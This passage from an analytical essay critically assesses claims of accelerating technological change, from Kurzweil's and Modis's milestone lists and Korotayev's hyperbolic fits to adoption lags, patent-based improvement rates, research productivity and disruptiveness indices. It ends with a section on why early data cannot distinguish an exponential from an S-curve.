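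Older lists of milestones could help show whether the gaps shrink only because memory fades or because change has sped up. If fading memory is the only cause, the gaps in a list made in 1900 would shrink towards 1900. If change has sped up towards some later date, the last gaps before 1900 should be much longer than a trend line converging on 1900 implies. Kurzweil's fifteen lists cannot provide this test because they all date from within a few decades of one another.

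### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's reply

The journalist Kevin Drum tested the line more simply. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he complained that the Countdown chart "cheats" because it stops about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. He wrote that the Singularity should therefore be imminent, not forty years away.

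Drum could have obtained any gap, not just a week, by choosing how close to the present to stop, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present never reaches zero. If gaps are about half the milestone's age, a milestone two weeks old has a gap of a week, and one from yesterday has a gap of half a day.

In The Technium, Kelly discussed Drum's extension and argued that someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have seen a singularity in 1800. This can be checked against Modis's canonical dates. With ages measured from 1800, the gap to the next milestone is 52% of the milestone's age for writing, 45% for Greek democracy, 73% for the invention of zero and 93% for the Renaissance, so the points still lie near the diagonal. The Industrial Revolution, dated to 1775, was 25 years old in 1800, so a gap of half its age would have put the next milestone within 13 years. The next one on Modis's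 list, modern physics, came 125 years later.

Kurzweil agreed that the line should not be extended. He wrote to Drum that extending a plot with two logarithmic axes is not valid and that the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. In his 2006 response to Kelly, he called the extension "utterly invalid". He said a forecaster needs a linear time axis and a logarithmic axis for the quantity, as in his chart of how long inventions take to spread, and must also check that the technologies behind the trend will not reach a limit.

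Kurzweil's rule about axes is sound, since an axis of years before the present cannot show future years. But Drum extended the line only from about 1975 to 2005, years that had already passed. If the line described a law, it should have held for those years too. Kurzweil's defence also means that the Countdown chart cannot predict a date, because doing so would require extending the line.

### Hyperbolas with an end date

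Measuring time from a fixed date in the future, instead of from the present, makes a forecast possible. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Lomonosov Moscow State University, presented a list of great transitions in 2003, from the origin of life to the information revolution. He plotted the number of transitions per year, which is 1 divided by the gap. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied this method both to Panov's list and to Modis's canonical milestones. Andrey Korotayev works on Big History, which treats the cosmos, life and human society as one story. His formula was

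rate = C / (end date − year)^β

He used the fitting procedure to set the end date. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, with a maximum of 1.

| List | C | β | End date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's canonical milestones | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's transitions | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

An exponent β so close to 1 means that growth is hyperbolic, with the rate doubling whenever the remaining time halves. For Modis's list, the formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in 29 CE and one per century in 1829. Korotayev pointed out that Kurzweil had called this pattern exponential, although an exponential curve fits the same data badly. The hyperbola also conflicts with Kurzweil's claim that the rate doubles every decade. Under Korotayev's formula, the rate took 100 years to double from 1829 and would take 14.5 years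 from 2000.

Korotayev doubted both lists until he saw how closely they agreed. Panov and Modis had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Of Panov's 30 references, 27 were Russian works or Russian translations. The individual milestones differ a good deal, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten and Panov seven, mostly with different names and dates. Korotayev concluded that the two men had independently found a real regularity in the development of life and society.

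If two lists disagree about the events but give the same curve, the curve may not depend on the events. Both lists begin billions of years ago, end in the late twentieth century and space their entries fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of age. Wherever the gap is about half the milestone's age, the rate is about 2 divided by the age, which is nearly Korotayev's formula. Setting every gap in Modis's list to half the milestone's age, measured from 2000, gives an R² of about 0.9985 on a logarithmic scale, almost as high as for the fit with an end date of 2029.

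The high R² is therefore very weak evidence for any particular end date. Moving that date from 2000 to 2029 lengthens the time between milestone and end date by 58% for a milestone in 1950, 5% for the Renaissance and 0.3% for agriculture. Only the last few gaps can be used to distinguish one end date from another. This may explain why analysts who start from Panov's transitions disagree about when the series ends. LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, reports that Panov's own trend pointed to a singularity in the two decades before LePoire wrote, while Korotayev's fit to Panov's list gives 2027.

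Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, came close to making this criticism himself. He applied the same method to the early universe, where the phases get longer as time passes, and obtained an R² of 0.999996, a correlation he wrote "seems too good". When each event comes much later than the one before, the gap between them is nearly the same as the time since the Big Bang, so the formula follows from the way he defined the rate. He concluded that this was not a good test for a singularity trend. His objection is weaker for the history of life on Earth, where successive ages differ by a factor of two or three rather than by thousands, but the gap and the age are not independent there either.

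Korotayev does not expect change to become infinitely fast in 2029. He compares that date with the "Doomsday" of von Foerster and colleagues, because world population left their hyperbola decades early, in the early 1970s by his account. He thinks the development of life and society as a whole has also begun to slow. Population is useful evidence because demographers estimate it without choosing milestones. It can confirm that humanity's growth accelerated for a long time, though not that a single law has held for four billion years.

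### Modis's model of complexity

Modis used the same gaps to argue that the acceleration was ending. His 2002 study pooled 302 dates from the thirteen lists. He sorted them into time intervals that widen further back in the past, and he treated each cluster of dates as one canonical milestone, 28 in all. To turn the gaps into a measure of complexity, he defined

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

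A milestone is important, on this definition, if it changes the world a great deal or if nothing comparable follows for a long time. Modis then assumed that all the canonical milestones are equally important, since they are the greatest events on anyone's list. This gives

complexity added = importance ÷ gap

With importance set at 1, the complexity that a milestone adds is 1 divided by the gap, which is the same as Panov's rate. The model doesn't measure complexity separately. If the Internet was twice as important as modern physics, its complexity value should be twice what this formula gives, and Modis warned that his error estimates left out this kind of uncertainty. The definition also implies, oddly, that a milestone added more complexity the sooner an equally important one followed it.

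Modis plotted complexity against each milestone's number in the series, from 1 to 28, because the recent milestones are too close together on an ordinary time axis to fit a curve. He fitted two curves. One is an exponential, in which each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before. The other is the slope of a logistic curve, a bell shape that peaks at the logistic curve's inflection point.

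Modis's "exponential" is hyperbolic in calendar time, because each gap is only 47% as long as the last and all the future gaps add up to about 25 years. This makes it closely related to Korotayev's curve. Modis did not test the exponential growth in calendar time that Kurzweil had in mind.

Modis preferred the bell curve to the exponential, with a "confidence level" of 70% against 30%. Each figure is roughly the chance of seeing a fit at least as poor if that curve were true, not the probability that the curve is right, and neither is low enough to rule its curve out. The bell curve has one more adjustable constant, and on Modis's error bars it fits better by more than an extra constant would normally achieve. But the two curves barely differ until the end of the series. For the gap after the milestone of about 1900, both give around 61 years, compared with an actual gap of 50. For the gap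 after 1950, the exponential gives 29 years and the bell curve 42, compared with an actual gap of 45. The choice between endless acceleration and decline therefore depends largely on the 45 years between the transistor and the Internet. Only one list supplied those dates, and Modis says he assigned their errors arbitrarily.

Modis's second argument was from common sense. By 2025 the exponential would put turning points of this size five days apart, and people alive in 2026 would have witnessed "all the change that can ever take place". That is a good reason to reject the exponential as a permanent law, but it does not show when the exponential fails or that a symmetrical decline follows. Modis relied on that symmetry when he inferred, from a peak around 1990, that the universe was about halfway through its life, with another 15 billion years to go. When he fitted Coren's thirteen events,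 the peak came around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement, given how coarse Coren's list is, but added that it must be fortuitous. The 130-year difference is negligible on the scale of the universe, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether technical change is speeding up now.

### Scoring the forecasts

The 2002 paper gives testable dates for future milestones. After the Internet milestone, which Modis placed in 1995, the exponential gives gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, and the bell curve gives gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis mistakenly counted from 2000, so he dated the bell curve's next milestones to 2038, 2083 and 2152. His own definition requires counting from the last milestone, in 1995, which moves the first of these dates to 2033.

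Modis (2020) used the corrected dates in an update also titled *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. The bell curve put the next milestone around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took this to confirm that the idea of a Singularity was unnecessary.

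Five years later, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) dated the next milestone, the emergence of AI, to 2023, which was earlier than forecast. It ranked AI with the Internet, nuclear energy and the printing press. The table compares this date with the forecasts. The dates for Korotayev's hyperbola come from applying his formula step by step from 1995.

| Curve | Milestones expected after 1995 |
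|---|---|
| Modis's exponential (2002) | 2008, 2015, 2018, then ever faster until about 2020 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola ending in 2029 | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2026, then ever faster |
| Modis's bell curve (2002) | 2033, 2078 |
| Modis's own count by 2026 | 2023 |

The bell curve came closer to the date of the next milestone than the exponential did. By Modis's count, the bell curve was 10 years too late and the exponential 15 years too early. But in 2002 Modis had also concluded that milestones would "henceforth be appearing less frequently", and on his later dating the next one came after 28 years, a shorter gap than the previous one of about 45. The fitted peak has also moved, from around 1990 in the 2002 fit to about seven-tenths of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2015, in the fit he published in 2026.

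This score also depends on what counts as a milestone, which nobody fixed in advance. Modis's 2026 list gives the 2023 milestone as "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". Social media had spread across much of the world long before then, so a list that counted it separately could date a milestone to around 2008, which would be a success for the exponential. If successive advances in AI were also counted separately, they could fill several of the dates on Korotayev's hyperbola. Schmidhuber's forecast of a radical change by 2015 has the same weakness. The rise of deep learning in the 2010s fits it well, but only if deep learning, rather than the chatbots of the 2020s, was the change that mattered.

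### The gaps up to 2023

For the 2025 paper, Modis left out cosmic history and covered only human history since the domestication of fire. He collected 128 dates, including lists from Sagan and Boyer, one he had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. ChatGPT's training text included the kind of timelines Modis had used before, so its list adds little independent evidence. He had also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and a few scientists suggested one or two additions each. The dates formed 14 clusters, ending with AI, and a bell curve fitted them with an R² of 0.985. Modis predicted the next milestone for around 2050 to 2052.

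*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reports a similar fit, with an R² of 0.980, and lists the dates of all 14 milestones. The table below shows the most recent gaps, calculated from those dates, and the last column shows the gaps implied by Modis's fitted curve.

| Milestone | Year | Gap to the next (years) | Gap on the fitted curve (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 | 318 |
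| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 | 149 |
| Modern physics | 1903 | 46 | 74 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 42 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 29 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | unknown | 27 |
| Next cluster, as forecast | 2050 | unknown | 35 |

The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. None is longer than the one before, so the milestones do not yet show a decline. The decline comes from the bell shape that Modis chose to fit. Even on his curve, the gap after AI is 27 years, slightly shorter than the last one, and the gaps begin to lengthen only after 2050. If the 28-year gap repeated, the next milestone would come in 2051, so a milestone around 2050 would fit a steady pace as well as it fits Modis's decline. Only the milestone after that, due around 2085, could distinguish the two.

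Modis writes that the compression has slowed noticeably in recent times, and the clearest sign of this is the two equal gaps of 46 years. Their equality depends on the date of modern physics, which is uncertain because it is an average over a scattered cluster that includes electricity, the telephone, the car and the aeroplane. Modis placed this cluster 104 years before 2000 in the 2025 paper and 97 years before in the 2026 paper. If the earlier date is used and the rest of the table is unchanged, the gaps are 96, 53, 46 and 28 years, so the seven-year shift removes the plateau and each gap is shorter than the last.

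The same gaps also offer little support for rapid acceleration. The rate rose from one milestone per 103 years in the nineteenth century to one per 28 years between 1995 and 2023. Measured between the midpoints of those two periods, the rate doubled about every 84 years. Kurzweil's figure is a doubling every decade, which is about eight times as fast.

The R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence for the bell curve than it appears, because it mostly reflects the last few points. Modis fits thirteen values of complexity, leaving out AI because its value depends on a gap that has not yet ended. On his scale, where complexity is 1 divided by the gap, fire has a value of 0.0000025 and the Internet 0.036. The first nine values are all below 0.0035, so they form a nearly flat row along the bottom of the chart, and any curve that stays low until the Renaissance fits them. Only the other four values determine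 the shape of the peak, and the bell curve has three adjustable constants. In 2025 Modis noted that everything before the Renaissance follows a purely exponential trend and hardly affects the bell.

A curve that never declines can fit the data equally well. With the dates printed in the 2026 paper, Modis's curve has an R² of about 0.95, a little below the figure he reports. An exponential that reaches 0.036 at the Internet milestone and grows by 57% with each milestone has an R² of about 0.96 on the same thirteen values. It describes early history poorly, since its value for fire is 65 times too high, but an error in such a small number barely affects R². A logarithmic scale would reveal that error but would not settle the dispute about the present, because the bell curve and a steeper exponential differ only in the last few milestones, whatever the scale.

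The two curves have nearly equal R² but predict different dates for future milestones. The exponential predicts the next milestone around 2041 and the one after it around 2052, while Modis's bell curve predicts them around 2050 and 2085. Two comparable milestones by the early 2050s would be strong evidence against the bell curve, if someone had settled beforehand what qualifies as a milestone and how to date it.

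## Measuring the paradigm shift rate by adoption, patents, papers and costs

Researchers can count telephone users and patents, or track the price of a solar panel, without ranking great events. But these records have gaps of their own, and most cover only part of what Kurzweil means by the paradigm shift rate. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) again used the term for both the introduction of new methods and their spread.

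### How fast inventions spread

Kurzweil's evidence in the talk was a chart called "Mass Use of Inventions", which shows how many years each invention took to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took half a century and the World Wide Web seven years. The Economist redrew the chart from Kurzweil's data, and DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, presented that version to Pew Research Center readers as showing ever faster adoption.

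In the chart, the speed of adoption doubled about every forty years on average, rather than every decade. Adoption time fell by a factor of seven between the telephone in 1876 and the public release of the Web in 1991, which is 2.8 halvings in 115 years. Kurzweil called the trend better than exponential, so the doubling time should be shorter than this average in the recent part of the chart.

The chart is also least reliable for recent inventions, because it includes an invention only after it has reached a quarter of the population. In 2005, an invention from 1991 could qualify only if it had taken fourteen years or less, while one from 1876 could have taken more than a century. Slow recent inventions are missing because they have not yet reached that share, so the line would slope downward even if inventions spread no faster than before.

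The starting date matters too. DeSilver dates the first sketch of the Web to 1989 and its release outside the laboratory to August 1991, a two-year difference in a figure of seven years. *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), a blog post about US households, avoids the problem by measuring the time a product took to go from 10% to 50% of households. By this measure, radio took five years, the cell phone six and the Internet seven, while the telephone took 32 and the dishwasher 33. Much of the contrast between radio and the Web on charts like Kurzweil's therefore comes from the years before a product was widely on sale.

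In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries after their invention. They seldom had a record of a technology's first use in a country, so they inferred the date from how its use later grew. In their model, use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep must have adopted late. For steam and motor ships, the model gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

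The average adoption lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn (2010) published. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average, and this rate was almost the same before and after 1950. Adoption has therefore been speeding up for two centuries, since long before the computer. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot continue forever. Half of the countries had personal computers within fifteen years of their invention, and at 4.3 years per decade, a fifteen-year lag would fall to zero for technologies invented about 35 years later.

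Comin and Hobijn left out nearly a third of their estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. They also found the method hard to apply where the data begin long after adoption.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work at the World Intellectual Property Organization to 31 technologies and 139 countries. They regressed the logarithm of the lag on the year of invention, which gives a percentage fall per year and hence a halving time:

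halving time = ln 2 / yearly rate of decline

The adoption lag shrinks by 1.11% for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves every 62 years. It halves every 57 years in developing economies and every 102 years in advanced ones, which already adopted technologies early. All three halving times are much longer than a decade.

For technologies invented after 1990, the adoption lag falls faster, by 5.7% a year, which halves it every twelve years. This estimate rests entirely on three generations of mobile network, 2G, 3G and 4G, so it supports Kurzweil less strongly than it appears to. The average lags were eight, seven and two years, so nearly all of the fall comes between 3G and 4G. The data record how many people live within reach of a network, not how many use it, and an operator that adds 4G already has masts and customers. Fink and colleagues advise caution about the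 advanced economies, for which they have only 12 observations.

A century of general acceleration cuts the lag by a factor of three, but the lags of two inventions from the same year can differ by a factor of four. Kidney transplants and solar cells both date from 1954, with lags of 14 and 56 years. Fink and colleagues date personal computers, cell phones and electric cars all to 1973, but the average lag is 14 years for the first two and 37 for electric cars. The dates are debatable. The one for electric cars refers to a General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on the road in the 1890s.

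Some of the older lags probably reflect when record-keeping started. The median, 90th and 99th percentile lags are all 69 years for tractors and all 51 years for fertiliser. Both figures put adoption in 1961, the year the United Nations' standard farm statistics begin. If many countries adopted these technologies earlier, the mid-century lags are too long and the later fall in lags is exaggerated.

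An adoption lag is also a poor measure of how much people use a technology. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once intensity of use is counted. The number of telephone calls, for example, can keep growing after the share of people who own a telephone reaches its limit of 100%.

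### Generative AI on the same clock

Generative AI has passed Kurzweil's threshold faster than anything on his chart. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reported that 39.4% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2024, 21 months after the release of ChatGPT. The personal computer had reached 20% three years after its mass-market launch.

Measured from ChatGPT's release, generative AI's adoption took at most a quarter of the Web's seven years, which means the speed of adoption has doubled at least once every sixteen years since 1991. But the transformer, the underlying network design, dates from 2017, and counting from then gives an upper limit of seven years, the same as for the Web. Both starting points are reasonable, since the Web's seven years are counted from two years before the browser that made it popular.

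Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, have tracked US use every quarter. In their current series, adoption was 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. This is higher than the figure first reported for that August, but the difference between the two figures is not growth. Adoption rose to 54.5% a year later, a gain of 9.9 percentage points, and reached 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, also 9.9 points higher than a year earlier. Adoption was very fast by historical standards, but its growth over this period was nearly linear.

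Usage data give much lower adoption rates. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI, while the survey by Bick and colleagues found 57.9%. The survey asks about any use of generative AI. Microsoft's measure covers selected websites and apps, not AI features inside other software, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains. This difference accounts for some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

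Worldwide, Microsoft's figure rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and to 18.8% in the second, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. It ranges from 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates to an average of 16.2% across the global South. If the worldwide figure kept rising by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a quarter, it would reach Kurzweil's 25% between mid-2027 and early 2028, about five years after ChatGPT's release.

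All of these figures measure how fast inventions spread. If a society made one invention per century and everyone adopted it within a month, the adoption measures would show an extremely high paradigm shift rate.

### How fast technologies improve

Costs and performance have the advantage that engineers record them in ordinary units. *Statistical basis for predicting technological progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares several forecasting rules using cost and production data for 62 technologies. One rule generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and assumes that cost falls exponentially with time. Another, proposed by the engineer Theodore Wright in 1936, relates cost to cumulative production, the number of units made so far.

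The two rules performed almost equally well, and a short derivation explains why. Suppose that cost falls and cumulative production x grows, both exponentially:

cost = a × e^(−mt) and x = b × e^(gt), so cost is proportional to x^(−m/g)

As long as production grows exponentially, Wright's rule and Moore's rule imply each other. Their predictions differ when production growth slows. If every doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years, cost falls by about 11% a year. If production then takes four years to double, Wright's rule predicts a fall of only 5% a year, while Moore's rule still predicts 11%. A smooth cost curve therefore does not show whether progress is automatic or depends on a growing market. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly with the forecasting horizon, so this error is roughly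 four times as large for a forecast twice as far ahead.

Most technologies have no long record of performance. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, filled the gap with patents. They sorted about five million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 domains, each of which serves one function with one body of knowledge. They then measured how central each domain's patents are in the network of citations, meaning how often a patent lies on a path of citations linking other patents. For 30 technologies with measured performance, they fitted the relation

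yearly improvement = e^(6.217 × centrality − 4.974) × a statistical correction

Centrality runs from 0 to 1, and each increase of 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by 1.86. In earlier work on the same 30 technologies, a closely related measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate.

The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management software. In the growth formula that Singh and colleagues use, these rates correspond to doubling times of about 36 years and less than four months. Any single figure for the pace of technology is an average over this range, so it depends on how much weight each domain gets.

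The method's fastest rates need some caution because they are the hardest to check against measured performance. Most of the fastest domains are software, and Singh and colleagues write that long-run performance measurements for software hardly exist.

It cannot detect acceleration within a domain either, because it assigns each domain one constant rate. Singh and colleagues defend this assumption by citing studies in which performance wanders randomly around a steady exponential. If they are right, Kurzweil's second level of growth is not a general feature of technologies. Progress as a whole could still speed up if fast domains such as software made up a growing share of it. The rates also don't measure changes of method. Since a domain is partly defined by its body of knowledge, inventors who switch to a different basic principle move into another domain, and the improvement rate describes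 progress between such switches.

### Innovations per person and ideas per researcher

In 2005, the year Kurzweil was announcing an acceleration, the physicist Jonathan Huebner reported a decline in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*. He took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. This rate peaked in 1873. By the early 2000s it had fallen to about seven innovations per billion people per year, the same as in 1600, and Huebner expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. US patents per person peaked in 1915.

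Dividing by population produces much of this result. Seven innovations a year per billion people meant about four in 1600, when roughly half a billion people were alive, and about 45 in 2005, when there were 6.5 billion. By Huebner's figures, the world was therefore producing important innovations about eleven times as often in 2005 as in 1600. The total is the relevant number for judging how often methods change. The rate per person is only a rough measure of how hard innovations are to make, since most of the billions of people added since 1873 had little chance to work in a laboratory.

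His numerator also comes from a list, although a much longer one than the milestone counts use. Historians may not yet recognise which recent innovations matter, which would produce an apparent decline near the present. Singh and colleagues avoid lists because lists tend to overstate single inventions, when much progress comes through a long series of improvements. John Smart, who studies accelerating change, made the related objection in *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World* (2005) that more and more innovation takes place inside machines and systems, where people do not notice it as a separate event. That is plausible, but it makes the claim of acceleration harder to test, since nobody can count innovations that go unnoticed.

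Modis, who also took part in the debate, sees a peak as Huebner does, but his 2002 study places it around 1990 rather than in 1873. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) single out their exchange and offer a third interpretation of the apparent slowdown since the 1970s. In their theory, periods of basic breakthroughs alternate with periods in which people improve and spread them. They expect a new acceleration after the 2030s and a slowdown late in the century.

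A sturdier version of Huebner's worry divides progress by the effort that goes into it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but sustaining that rate in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its original level, halving about every ten years. Over some 21 doublings, each doubling took on average about 14% more research effort than the one before.

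In the chip industry, an eighteenfold increase in research effort only kept the doubling time constant, whereas Kurzweil expects growing investment to accelerate progress. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the US economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

Singh and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Magee and others, who found steady exponential improvement even in technologies whose yearly number of patents did not grow exponentially. This suggested to them that the trend does not depend on effort. But patents are a loose measure of effort, since a firm can spend ten times as much on research and file the same number. The chip figures measure spending directly, so they are better evidence on this question.

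The fall in productivity depends on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a doubling in 2014 added billions. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, research productivity would have risen sharply. Percentages are the natural choice for testing claims of exponential growth, but the data don't require them. A given percentage gain in computing may also be worth more or less to users than it was forty years earlier.

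### Disruptive papers and breakthrough patents

A more direct way to look for changes of method is to ask whether later researchers still build on the older work. Park, Leahey and Funk did this for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023). Their index looks at the works that appear within five years of a given paper:

disruptiveness = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

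F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. The index is 1 if all these works cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both. A paper with F = 30, B = 10 and R = 60 scores (30 − 10)/(30 + 10 + 60), or 0.2.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about constant, so their share shrank as the literature grew. For the frequency of paradigm shifts, this number matters more than the average score, and it shows neither a decline nor an acceleration.

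Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing data produce most of the fall. If a database records no references for a paper, B and R are zero and the paper scores 1. Such gaps are more common in older records. Suppose that papers with recorded references keep averaging 0.02, while the share without them shrinks from 10% to 1%. The overall average then falls from 0.118 to 0.030, a drop of 75%, although science has not changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with no recorded references, little of the decline was left.

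Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a statistically significant decline remains even with their critics' data and exclusions. They added that the critics' database contained nearly three times as many papers without references as theirs did. With millions of papers, though, even a small decline is statistically significant, so the dispute is mainly about how large the decline is. Reference lists have also grown longer. The more references a paper has, the more later works will cite at least one of them, which raises B and R and lowers the index whatever the paper's contents. The original fall of over 90% is therefore not a safe estimate of how much science has changed.

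A patent's importance can be measured from its wording instead of its citations. Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy, in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), compared the texts of US patents going back to 1840. They rated a patent as important if it resembled later patents much more than earlier ones, and counted the highest-rated as breakthroughs. The breakthroughs came in waves, dominated by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980.

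Waves are hard to reconcile with a smooth doubling every decade, and they better fit the alternation that Grinin and colleagues describe. The index misses methods that nobody patents, and recent patents can't be scored until later ones exist for comparison. It also depends on patents being written in comparable language across 170 years. Still, it comes closer than adoption times or cost curves to measuring when new methods appear.

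### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | Result | Main bias | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to reach a quarter of the US population | 50 for the telephone, 7 for the Web | Slow recent inventions are missing | Speed of spread |
| Adoption lag across countries | Halves every 62 years of invention date | Many estimates are unusable, and recent ones rest on mobile networks | Speed of spread |
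| Cost curves | Roughly exponential falls | Time and production are hard to separate | Speed of improvement |
| Improvement estimated from patents | 1.9% to 228.8% a year, constant in each domain | Few measurements for software | Speed of improvement within a method |
| Innovations per person | Peak in 1873 | Choice of list, and division by world population | Frequency of innovation per head |
| Research productivity | Halves about every ten years for chips | Depends on percentages as the unit | Effort needed to keep up the speed |
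| Disruptiveness index | Falling average, steady number of highly disruptive works | Missing references and longer reference lists | Changes of method, through citations |
| Breakthrough patents | Waves in the 1880s, the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1980 | Unpatented methods are missing | Changes of method, through wording |

The history of the chip shows how several of these verdicts can be correct at once. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold at a constant growth rate. The research effort behind it rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. A forecaster could accurately report an explosion by charting the number of transistors, a steady pace by charting its growth rate, or a collapse by charting the growth rate per researcher.

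The average can also fall when the total does not. If a field publishes 10,000 papers a year and 100 of them overturn earlier work, the share is 1%. If it later publishes 100,000 papers a year and 100 still do so, the share falls to 0.1%, but the number of upheavals per year is unchanged. Similar reasoning applies to patents after 1980. Park and colleagues found that their average disruptiveness fell, while Kelly and colleagues found a wave of breakthroughs. The average over all patents can fall while the number of breakthroughs rises, and the two groups also identify breakthroughs in different ways.

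The disruptiveness index and the breakthrough index relate most directly to how often methods change, and neither shows a rate that doubles every ten years.

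## Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Neither Kurzweil nor Modis thinks a growth curve can rise forever. They disagree about how far away the ceiling is, and measurements taken far below a ceiling contain almost no information about its height.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

A logistic curve has three constants: the ceiling K, the initial growth rate k, and the midpoint t₀, the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling.

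y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

y ≈ (K × e^(−kt₀)) × e^(kt)

This is an ordinary exponential. Early data determine its growth rate k and its starting level, which is the product in brackets, but not the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ separately. The product is the same if the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, or if the ceiling is 1,000 times as high and the midpoint comes only about ten doubling times later.

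The two curves part slowly. Dividing the matching exponential by the logistic curve gives 1 + e^(k(t − t₀)). When growth has reached a fraction p of the ceiling, the second term equals p/(1 − p), so

excess of the exponential over the S-curve = p / (1 − p)

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential stands above the S-curve by | Growth rate, compared with the initial rate | Initial doubling times left until the midpoint |
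|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 11% | 90% | 3.2 |
| 13% | 15% | 87% | 2.7 |
| 25% | 33% | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

If a single measurement may be off by a factor of two, growth can be halfway to its ceiling before any one point clearly departs from an exponential. With many measurements, the difference can be detected earlier because their errors partly cancel. But an analyst must also estimate the growth rate from the same data, and choosing a slightly slower exponential removes most of the difference. Between 1% and 25% of the ceiling, an exponential with a growth rate about 8% lower than the logistic curve's initial rate stays within 6% of that curve.

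Perfect data would remove the problem if the curve really is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) note in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that three exact values determine all three constants. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 100 might pass through 1, 3.88 and 13.91 at equal intervals, and solving for K gives back 100. The calculated ceiling falls to 61 if the middle reading is 3% too high and rises to 385 if it is 3% too low. If the reading is 4% too low, growth appears faster than exponential, so the calculation gives no ceiling.

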